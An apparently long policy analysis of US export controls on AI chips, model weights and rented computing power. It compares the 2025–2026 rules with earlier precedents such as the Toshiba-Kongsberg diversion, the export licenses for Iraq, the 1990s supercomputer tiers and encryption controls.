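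The total is even less informative about chips because it covers many kinds of cases. The first ten convictions in BIS's list for fiscal 2025 include cases involving guns and drug drones bound for Mexico, stolen vehicles, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a grinding machine for Russia, but none involving AI chips. Even if prosecutors had charged all 17 chip defendants in 2025, and BIS counted each as one indictment, they would make up about a tenth of that year's total. BIS could publish the number of chip cases separately, along with the date of the first offense in each, without harming any investigation.

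Cases also lag behind the conduct they concern. The 2025 indictments mostly involve earlier conduct, some from before the change of administration, and agents had often worked on them for years. Decisions made in 2025 will show up more clearly in the 2027 figures. Smuggling, however, can respond within weeks when a rule changes. If BIS and Beijing both let H200s flow freely, for instance, there would be less reason to smuggle them, and a drop in cases would not mean that investigators had become less effective.

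Prices could help show how hard smuggling is, as they did for Russia. The Financial Times found that smuggled servers with Nvidia's newest chips sold in China in mid-2025 for about 50% more than in the United States. A rising premium would suggest that smuggling had become harder, unless Chinese demand had grown. Buyers evidently had little trouble finding sellers at that price, and a 50% markup would easily cover the cost of front companies and false paperwork.

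The size of the alleged schemes is more telling evidence. If smugglers really moved $510 million of servers in a few weeks of 2025, earlier enforcement had not deterred them much. The charges followed about ten months later, which is fast compared with the Cadence case and reflects well on the investigators. But to find out whether diversion is falling, BIS would need a measure that does not depend on catching criminals. It could visit a random sample of licensed AI servers each year and publish the share that its officers could not find.

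## How earlier control regimes failed

A November 1997 law required the Commerce Department to inspect every high-performance computer exported to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The department completed 27% of the inspections due on the first year's exports. The program is the closest precedent for the AI chip rules because it also used country groups and performance limits. Two cases from the 1980s, involving Japanese machine tools for the Soviet navy and American goods for Iraq, went wrong at an earlier stage, when officials were deciding whether to allow the sales.

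### Toshiba's milling machines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on which goods to keep from Communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a voluntary arrangement not based on a treaty. It had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. CoCom listed the restricted goods, but each member's own officials issued the licenses and decided how closely to check them.

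In 1980 the Soviet Union was looking for machines that could cut very smooth submarine propellers, which are quieter and harder to track. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organization linked to the KGB, according to King's College London. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to supply nine-axis milling machines, which can cut complicated curved surfaces. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied their computerized controllers. No CoCom member could legally make this sale, but Toshiba Machine wanted the $17 million contract, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

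The companies evaded the ban by describing the equipment as simpler models that CoCom permitted. The controls failed because licensing officials in Japan and Norway relied on these descriptions. An engineer who visited the factory would probably have noticed that the equipment did not match the paperwork.

The Soviet Union had the machines by the end of 1984. The sale came to light after an employee of the Japanese trading company that arranged it wrote to CoCom in late 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the allegation when Japan's trade ministry asked about it. Japanese police did not act until 1987, after American officials pressed the matter. Lawyers hired by the parent company then concluded that Toshiba Machine's top managers had knowingly authorized the sale. Their report described stifled whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

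Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports, and the US government worked with Japan and Norway to strengthen their control systems, according to a paper in the CIA archive. In September 1987, President Reagan called the diversion serious but argued that the problem was broader than the two companies (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress nevertheless banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years in 1988.

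Officials who license AI chips are vulnerable in the same way when someone inside the manufacturer helps the buyer, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. But a false description of the product is less useful today, because there are few models of advanced AI chip and an independent laboratory has to test samples of any H200-class chips bound for China. Smugglers can more easily lie about the buyer.

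Controls on AI chips can also work despite small leaks that would defeat a control on the milling machines used to make propellers. A few of those machines could supply the Soviet navy with propellers for years, while a few AI servers would add almost nothing to China's computing power.

### Licenses for Iraq

American companies rarely needed to lie to get licenses to sell dual-use goods to Iraq. Between 1985 and 1990, the Commerce Department approved 771 licenses worth $1.5 billion and rejected 39 applications, according to GAO's *Iraq* (1994). It returned another 323 applications without action, mostly because they lacked information. Most of the approved items were computers and other electronics, but Commerce also licensed helicopters and machine tools. Three licenses for heavy trucks made up more than $1 billion of the total, but Commerce later said the exporters never shipped the trucks.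 The other licenses therefore covered less than $500 million in goods.

Commerce officials told GAO that they had little legal basis for refusing exports to Iraq. The national security controls were aimed mainly at Communist countries, and Iraq was not on the list of controlled countries. Commerce could deny an item on national security grounds only if it expected Iraq to pass it on to a listed country. The State Department had removed Iraq from its list of countries that support terrorism in 1982, and most controls on missile technology and on chemical and biological weapons did not exist until the late 1980s. More licensing officers could not have corrected the failure, because it lay in deciding which countries and uses the controls should cover.

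Other departments saw few of the applications. Commerce sent 63, or about one in 18, to the State Department for foreign policy review. State recommended approving 58 and rejecting five, and Commerce followed its advice every time. On this evidence, the problem was that Commerce gave State few chances to object. The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, contended in its *Study* that Commerce approved some sales without consulting Defense, State or Energy when federal rules required it to. It also said that the buyers included organizations that US intelligence knew were working on nuclear weapons and missiles.

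Commerce's records were also unreliable. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Commerce prepared a list of the licenses for a congressional subcommittee. Its inspector general later found that officials had altered 68 of the 771 entries, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. On the truck licenses, they had changed "vehicles designed for military use" to "commercial utility cargo trucks" or simply "vehicles". They also changed the department's permanent files, so an auditor relying only on those files would not have known about the military descriptions. Dennis Kloske, who had run export administration, denied any intent to deceive and said the changes made the list more accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). By June 1992 the altered list had become a central issue in the dispute over American aid to Iraq before the war, and the House Judiciary Committee was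 considering whether to ask for an independent counsel to investigate that aid, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

Even the reported number of refusals was misleading. When Commerce released an edited list in March 1991, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the government had rejected 362 applications. That figure equals the 39 rejections that GAO counted plus the 323 applications that Commerce returned, so it was about nine times the number of outright rejections.

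The best-documented check from this period concerned arms rather than dual-use goods. In 1988 the State Department licensed the sale of 4,000 mortar fuses to a military unit in the United Arab Emirates. In July 1990 someone alleged that the fuses had gone to Iraq. In February 1991 GAO asked the US embassy to inspect them, but the embassy sent a faxed assurance from the Emirates instead. It then declined to arrange a visit for GAO because asking to see the ammunition warehouse was politically sensitive. Embassy staff accounted for every fuse in July 1992, two years after the allegation.

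The fuses had not gone to Iraq, but a seller of stolen goods would have had plenty of time to move them. Officials also accepted written assurances when licensing exports. They approved two sales of communication equipment to Iraq's military after an air force official and a civil aviation official certified that the equipment would be used at civilian airports.

Like the recent approvals of H200-class chips for China, the Iraqi licenses followed a decision by senior policymakers to allow trade with the buyer's country. Licensing officers can follow such a policy correctly and still approve sales that the government later regrets. The legal position is different now because BIS has explicit authority to refuse AI chips to China, and its rules for referring applications give Defense, Energy and State a regular chance to object. Unless someone alters the file, an approval now also leaves a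 clearer record of who agreed to it.

### Country tiers for supercomputers

Supercomputers were easy to control at first because only a few companies made them. The United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports in 1984. American rules set limits in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, MTOPS is a calculated maximum, not a measurement of how fast the machine does useful work.

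In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons users; above 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Sales essentially prohibited |

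Like the supercomputer rules, the AI Diffusion Rule grouped countries by risk, but it added national caps on total computing power. The supercomputer rules limited only the performance of each machine, so a civilian company in China could buy any number of computers just below 7,000 MTOPS.

The change greatly reduced licensing. Commerce approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, GAO reported in September 1998. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. Some officials and companies told GAO that the industry lacked the information to do this, particularly in China, where it was hard to tell military and civilian organizations apart.

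Two diversions soon showed that computers could still reach foreign military research sites. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty in 1998 to illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that a distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha.

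The government also had poor records of resales. Exporters had to report who used their computers, but one company listed the use of several machines as "resale" and another named only one of its many resellers. German officials told GAO that they did not enforce American restrictions on reexporting unlicensed computers. An unlicensed computer sold to Germany could therefore be resold to another country without either government checking the new buyer.

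### Ten days to object

Congress responded with the 1997 law, which required exporters to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce circulated the notice to Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and any of those four agencies could object within ten days. If one did, the exporter had to apply for a license. Otherwise, it could ship without one.

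By March 19, 1999, after about 13 months, Commerce had received 938 notices, more than half of them for China. Officials objected to 101, let 828 go ahead and returned nine as incomplete, GAO reported in September 1999. The 101 sales then needed a license, and Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action. A returned application also blocked the sale unless the exporter applied again, so the process at least temporarily stopped 85 sales, about 9% of those in the notices.

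Reviewers caught nine proposed sales to suspect buyers that had previously received computers without a license. Commerce pointed out that these were only 2.61% of earlier unlicensed exports. GAO replied that they showed the process was working. This seems right, since exporters had already judged these buyers safe. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which raised 59 objections, knew of ties between Chinese telecommunications companies and the military that a computer seller might easily have missed.

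The notices were a fairly efficient use of officials' time. Reviewers had to study about 70 a month, and most sales went ahead within ten days. The main weakness was that Commerce had no system for tracking whether exporters resubmitted applications it had returned, and relied on licensing officers to remember.

### Inspections required by law

The same law required Commerce to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country, whether or not it needed a license. Results for the first year's exports varied widely:

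| Country | Computers exported | Inspections completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Officials inspected 52% of the computers outside China. They could not visit 105 computers in China that had arrived before June 1998, because China considered inspections an infringement of its sovereignty. China agreed that month to allow visits under certain conditions, but another 82 computers that arrived later did not meet them.

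Commerce was partly at fault for the second group. An inspection in China required a Chinese government certificate for the buyer, and Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one for unlicensed computers until February 1999. For about eight months after the agreement, companies could lawfully ship computers that American officials could not inspect. A short regulation requiring the certificate in June 1998 would have helped more than additional inspectors.

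Commerce rated all 104 completed inspections favorable. It did not count an inspection it had not yet closed, which found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user. The favorable ratings were therefore weak evidence of how often diversion occurred.

Inspectors had to record serial numbers, look for upgrades, and find out who had remote access to the computer and why. An AI data center needs much the same checks today. In practice, GAO told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2000), a visit mainly confirmed that the machine was there. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing. Finding out would have required experts to examine its internal data, which was costly and intrusive. Commerce officials said they might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did.

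Britain, France and Germany carried out these checks themselves and sent Washington the results, rather than let American officials make the visits. This spared American officials the travel and avoided the dispute over sovereignty, but they had to trust the other government.

Commerce complained that the mandatory visits were taking investigators away from other cases and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. It gave GAO no analysis to support the forecast and could not name a check it had missed for this reason. But it was right about the trend. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that the backlog had reached about 700 checks, some for computers no longer advanced enough to control. The House still voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the requirements.

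### Limits that computers outgrew

In 1992 Commerce had defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000, or between 31 and 62 times that level. Officials raised the limits repeatedly to keep up. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the level at which an exporter needed a license rose as follows:

| Date of announcement | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
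|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in about six years, an average of one doubling roughly every 15 months. The increases came in jumps with long gaps between them.

The rules could lag so far behind the market that they covered ordinary desktop computers. When GAO reviewed them in November 1999, two ordinary processors already exceeded the notice level of 2,000 MTOPS. One was Motorola's G4, which ran at 2,469 MTOPS and which Apple was using in desktop computers. Anyone exporting such a computer to a tier 3 country had to notify Commerce, and Commerce had to inspect it. In July, the administration had proposed raising the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS, but by law it had to wait six months after reporting the change to Congress. The wait gave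 Congress time to consider the change, but it was long for a market in which Motorola expected to sell a 4,630 MTOPS processor by the following summer.

The inspection level was worse because the law fixed it at 2,000 and the administration could not raise it. Congress later tied it to the notice level. The notices ended on March 20, 2001, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

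The administration justified higher limits by saying that slower computers were so widely available that nobody could control them. GAO accepted that computers were improving quickly but reasonably objected that officials had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". A 1995 study by Stanford researchers, which the administration relied on heavily, had predicted without supporting data that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997. The administration nevertheless set the limit for military users at 2,000 MTOPS, and officials could not explain why they chose that figure.

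Officials also had to predict which computers companies would sell next, and they sometimes guessed too high. In 2002 they raised the limit above which exports needed a license to 190,000 MTOPS, because they expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to become common. IT World Canada reported that GAO later found only one of ten manufacturers selling such a server.

Choosing a sensible limit also required knowing what foreign governments could do with the computers. GAO found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, the administration had not determined which performance levels mattered to which countries. In December 2000, GAO reported that the latest justification to Congress described only 22 military uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers below the new limit. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for a new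 review and had used parts of the old one.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

Even a well-chosen limit would have had a gap, because it applied to each computer separately. Users could cluster many ordinary computers and divide a large calculation among them. Commerce's advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. More than a year later, the government set its limit for a single computer at 28,000 MTOPS.

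For example, a desktop computer with a common Pentium III processor was rated at 1,710 MTOPS in late 1999, below the level that required a license or even a notice. Seventeen had a combined rating of 29,070 MTOPS, above the August 2000 limit, and 41 had a combined rating of just over 70,000. These totals overstate the usable performance, since the computers lose time exchanging data, but officials would not have thought it odd for a university to order 41 desktop computers.

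Clusters were harder to use than to build. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people all over the world, including in China and India, had the skills to assemble one. But running hundreds of separate calculations on a cluster was laborious without the software that came with a commercial supercomputer. Clusters also work poorly on problems whose parts constantly depend on each other, though they work well when each computer can work on its own part for a long time.

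The controls therefore still burdened buyers somewhat, but the MTOPS rating of a single machine no longer showed how much computing power they could assemble. The rating was also a poor guide to the performance of one machine, because it depended mostly on processor speed and left out how quickly the processor could get data from memory. In 1997 experts found that actual performance differed from the rating by as much as a factor of two. Commerce's advisers considered three replacements, but none would have dealt with clusters. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement approved a better measure in December 2005, nearly seven years after the advisers reported on clusters.

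### How AI chips differ

Like MTOPS, TPP measures theoretical performance and ignores memory. Companies build AI data centers by linking thousands of chips, so a limit on each chip cannot cap a buyer's total computing power. The 1990s rules rated each computer separately, while the AI Diffusion Rule added up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access does the same for computing power that a data center supplies to Chinese companies. Adding up TPP can in principle limit a buyer's total, but officials have to know which chips belong to the same buyer.

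Concentrated production makes AI chips easier to control, but American companies and their partners also dominated the market for powerful computers in the 1990s. Those computers were hard to control because they used nearly the same processors as office machines, which companies sold worldwide in huge numbers. Advanced AI chips are a separate product, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Office laptops are still far below the AI chip threshold, although a few gaming graphics cards have crossed it.

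AI chips are not scarce, however. In 1999 the Defense Department argued that nobody could control computers with four or eight processors because companies would sell millions. GAO cited forecasts for 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor computers and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. By May 2026, BIS had approved more H200-class chips for China alone than both forecasts combined. Those approvals came from just 21 applications, averaging about 42,000 chips each. Officials can examine 21 buyers closely, which they could not do for Pentium computers that any office or school might buy.

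Size also helps officials find AI chips. A room full of desktop computers looked like an ordinary office in 1999, while a data center with 10,000 AI chips needs more than ten megawatts of power. A buyer limited to weaker chips needs an even larger site. If each weaker chip has a quarter of the performance and uses half the power, replacing 10,000 advanced chips takes 40,000 weaker ones and twice the electricity. China could build some data centers this way, but they would be harder to hide than a 1990s cluster.

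The size of AI data centers also makes inspections harder. Under the 1997 law, officials had to find 390 computers in a year, and they found about a quarter of them. One large data center can hold more than 1,000 servers, so a similar law for AI chips would be unworkable unless inspectors could check a sample. Inspectors would also have to watch for customers using the chips over the internet. Such remote use was a minor question on the 1990s checklist, but it is now a main reason for building these data centers.

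### Delay and added cost

Despite these leaks, the older controls probably slowed some buyers down. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that CoCom's effect became clear after the Soviet bloc collapsed and Western observers saw how poor its technology was. Central planning would have held the bloc back anyway, so the controls were only part of the cause.

The leaks were large. Wrubel cites reports that the Soviet Union had illegally obtained 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s, with the help of about 2,000 agents, smugglers and middlemen. It copied IBM's large computers and the Apple II, and saved hundreds of millions of dollars in research. But it had to pay for this network, and by the time it had copied a computer, the original manufacturer was often working on a better one.

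In 1998 observers estimated that Russia was three to ten years behind the West in developing computers, and an Energy Department official said it had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS. India's best computers were thought to be about as fast, and they used American processors. China had announced one at 13,000 MTOPS, which US officials could not confirm. If computing power doubled every 15 months, as the tier 3 limit roughly did, a computer three years behind the West's had about a fifth of the performance. Economic problems and a lack of customers also held Russia back, so again the lag is not a direct measure of what the controls achieved.

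The controls had clearer effects on individual sales. After objections to their sales, some exporters supplied less powerful computers, below 2,000 MTOPS. The Changsha institute's computer went back to the United States in 1997. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the IBM computers from its weapons laboratory to a commercial center. The laboratory had probably benefited from them by then, but it lost them sooner than it otherwise would have. Higher prices for Western electronics sent to Russia after 2022 suggest a similar mix of leaks and added cost.

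The effect of a delay depends on what the buyer lacks. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarized, concluded that powerful computers would help China's nuclear weapons program most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. Russia had less to gain because it already had extensive test data. A country making its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers, so even a perfectly enforced limit on supercomputers would hardly have slowed it.

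## Controls on model weights and rented computing power

A supercomputer shipped to China in 1998 left a customs record, and an inspector could at least try to find the machine. A trained AI model is a file, so a company that sends a copy abroad over the internet files no customs declaration and still has the original. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, or takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

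When a customer in Shenzhen rents computing power from a data center in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data and results cross the border. The evidence of the rental is in the operator's contracts, bills and access logs, which BIS normally sees only if the operator hands them over.

### A control code for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security created a code for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It chose weights because the basic designs of AI models are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, while training new weights for a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips. The code covered closed (unpublished) weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That was roughly double the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie, so the control did not apply to any existing model.

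Sending controlled weights to any country required a license, and BIS would presume denial unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. Companies from those countries could use a license exception to keep weights anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5, if the facility met BIS's security standards. An American developer could therefore have run its model in a secure data center in Brazil, but probably could not have gotten a license to give a Brazilian bank a copy.

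A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on controlled chips. For example, a French company that trained a model of this size on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed an American license to send the weights to a customer in São Paulo. BIS could not have learned about the transfer from an American seller or a shipping record, because there would have been neither.

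BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies, number 28 on its list of signs that should make a seller ask more questions. It covered customers in a partner country whose parent company was elsewhere, such as the German subsidiary of an Indian group. If a cloud company trained an advanced model for that subsidiary and gave it the weights, the parent might obtain them.

### What BIS would have needed to know

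To enforce the control, officials would have needed to know:

- How many operations the developer used to train each model.
- Whether the developer had published the weights, or had started from someone else's published model.
- How many operations it would take to match the best published model, because the control exempted closed models trained with less.
- Where each copy was, who could open it, and who ultimately owned the company holding it.
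- Whether the facility met the security standards.
- Which chips the developer used, if it trained the model abroad.

Outsiders can only estimate the number of operations. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips of the H100 class for 145 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If the company gets 30% of the maximum speed, the total is 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% it is 1.25 × 10²⁶. An official who knew the number of chips and the exact dates still couldn't tell whether the model was over the limit.

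Closed models built on published ones needed a second calculation, because they were controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If a company took an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and added 4 × 10²⁵, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁶ and the 25% mark would be 6 × 10²⁵. The added training would fall below that mark, so the new closed model would not be controlled, even though its total was well over the general limit.

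BIS had started to build one source of information in September 2024, when it proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The reports would not have covered the French company. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The threshold in 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its models used "considerably less", and notes that the count includes the later stages of training. A control meant for the most advanced models would therefore have missed most of one leading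 developer's models less than two years after BIS wrote it, though it might still have caught the largest ones.

AI developers have learned to get more from each operation, so a fixed limit on training operations covers fewer of the models that matter. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, whereas they had to keep raising the limits on supercomputers. If the operations needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later.

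IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOPs, for domestic laws on large AI developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that regulators should also consider what a model can do. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, and that AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. An export official relying on public estimates could therefore have told Anthropic to get licenses for models that were under the licensing threshold.

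BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and none of the new controls it added that month covers weights. Proposals for a better measure than a count of operations come mainly from AI companies and do not concern exports. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss accounts for better methods in that stage. But it leaves out what a model learns later, when developers train it to write code or solve scientific problems. Officials would also have to get the figure from the developer.

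### Encryption software in the 1990s

The US government has tried to control the export of software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption programs as munitions, and exporters needed a license from the State Department. Companies could export mass-market software fairly freely only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which made the encryption much easier to break.

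Publication was the first problem for export controls on encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The rules also depended on the medium. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook with printed encryption code could be exported without a license, but a floppy disk with the same code needed one. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP code and rebuilt the program legally.

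Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in 1999 that the licensing rules for source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

The technical limit did not last either. At the end of 1996, the government moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys under certain conditions. In 1998, a civil liberties group cracked a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Foreign companies were already selling stronger products, so American companies were losing business.

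In January 2000, Commerce largely stopped requiring individual licenses for encryption exports. Companies could export retail encryption products to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could publish source code after emailing the government the code's internet address. In 2021, BIS dropped the email requirement for most published code. Officials spent little time on the notifications, but learned only about people who chose to comply.

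Closed AI model weights are easier to protect than encryption software. Phil Zimmermann wanted people to copy PGP, his encryption program, while an AI company loses money if a rival gets its model. Few companies can train a leading model, and a foreign competitor cannot rebuild one from a textbook. It is unclear whether courts would treat model weights as speech, since they can be a trillion numbers that nobody can read.

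A license requirement adds little protection because an AI company would rarely want to send its best model to a Chinese competitor anyway. The larger danger is theft, which a license requirement does not prevent. The security standards were probably the most useful part of 4E091, since inspectors could have checked compliance at a small number of data centers. The exemption for published weights also left a large gap. If BIS had refused to let a company send its model to one customer in Brazil, the company could still have published the weights online, where anyone could download them, including people in China.

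### Renting chips before November 2026

In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the service of providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore usually rent them in another country. BIS warned in May 2025 that cloud companies might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for weapons or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial customers.

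In January 2024 Commerce also proposed that American cloud providers collect and verify the names, addresses and owners of foreign customers, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finished it when the administration changed a year later.

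In the November 2026 rule, which Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, BIS regulates the chips rather than declaring computing services to be exports. Under the EAR, a change in how an item is used inside a foreign country can count as a transfer, so a foreign data center that starts serving a Chinese company may need a license for chips it already has. This apparently leaves a gap in the United States, because renting chips in Virginia involves no export, reexport or foreign transfer.

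### The limit of 12 million TPP

The license requirement begins when customers based or owned in Macau or a Group D:5 country get more than 12 million TPP. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The limit is exactly 750 of the 16,000-TPP chips in the Malaysian order. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit.

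The limit is low compared with the old threshold for weights. Suppose a customer rents 750 chips and gets 40% of their maximum speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about ten and a half years. Training one with 10²⁵ would take just over a year, which is slow but possible.

TPP measures speed, not total use. A customer that rents 800 chips for a week gets less computing done than one that rents 700 for a year, but only the first is over the limit. Cloud companies often rent chips by the hour, so they have to watch for short peaks as well as long contracts.

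The chips in linked data centers count together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. Installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not free them from the control, because the usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

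Sellers need a license only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use when they ship. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller who delivers 100 servers to an operator with no Chinese customers has probably done nothing wrong if the operator signs a Chinese customer a year later. But the seller cannot claim ignorance if it has read in the operator's brochure that a Chinese app maker will rent the whole building.

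After delivery, the duty moves to whoever owns or operates the data center or makes the transfer. It applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as an investor who buys the building with the servers inside.

### Two linked data centers

Suppose an operator has one data center in Johor, Malaysia, and another in Batam, Indonesia. Both use chips with a TPP of 16,000. In January 2027, the operator takes on a customer, a Singapore software company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

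| Month | Event | Johor (million TPP) | Batam (million TPP) | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The customer rents 500 chips in Johor | 8.0 | 0 | No |
| March | It rents 300 in Batam, which runs separately | 8.0 | 4.8 | No |
| June | The operator links the sites so that they share work | 8.0 | 4.8 | Yes, the total is 12.8 |
| August | The customer gives up 60 chips in Batam | 8.0 | 3.84 | No, the total is 11.84 |
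| October | A Hong Kong company rents 50 chips in Johor | 8.8 | 3.84 | Depends on whether customers count together |

In June a network engineer changed how the sites share work, perhaps to save electricity. The operator needed a license before making this change, even though nobody had signed a contract, shipped a chip or rented out another server. Its lawyers would have to review the network plans as well as the customer list.

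The rule's introduction leaves the October case unclear, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer separately, both are below it, although the software company is only just under at 11.84 million TPP. If all Chinese-owned customers count together, the total is 12.64 million TPP and the operator needs a license. An operator with 20 small Chinese-owned customers would then have to add up their use every time one of them expanded. BIS could clarify in one sentence of guidance whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together.

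A determined customer can also get around the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. If it rents 700 chips from each of ten operators, it has 7,000 in total, but each operator sees a customer below the limit. Training one large model across ten companies' buildings would be slow and awkward. Running a finished model for millions of users is much easier to divide, because each site can answer its own share of the requests.

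### Who could notice a breach

The operator is best placed to notice a violation. It knows how many chips each account uses, and its software records when and where jobs run. But its records name only the account holder, which may be a reseller. If a Malaysian cloud company rents 800 chips from the operator and sublets them to a firm in Shenzhen, the operator has to ask the Malaysian company who its clients are. The rule covers indirect access, but a reseller may refuse to name its clients to a company that could poach them.

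The exemption for commercial recommender systems is even harder to check. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and developers train them on the same chips as other AI models. Electricity bills and chip usage would look much the same for both, so the operator has to either inspect the customer's software or accept a written statement.

Others see smaller parts of the arrangement. A bank may notice payments from Shenzhen for a Singapore company's account. The chip manufacturer knows how many chips the operator bought but usually not who rents them. Exporters selling to American-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS can use those reports to learn where the chips went, so it at least knows which buildings to ask about.

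An export control officer who visits Johor can count servers but may not see the contracts. The best leads would probably come from employees, rival operators, or Chinese developers who publish the number of chips they used. BIS would need people who follow technical papers and company announcements, and it has few specialists to spare.

### The 90-day deadline

Data centers already above the limit when BIS published the rule must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19, 2026) or face future export restrictions. An operator that applied on November 19 would get its answer on the deadline if BIS took the full 90 days the regulations allow. If the case took 210 days, the median that companies selling mainly to China reported to CSIS, the answer would arrive in mid-June.

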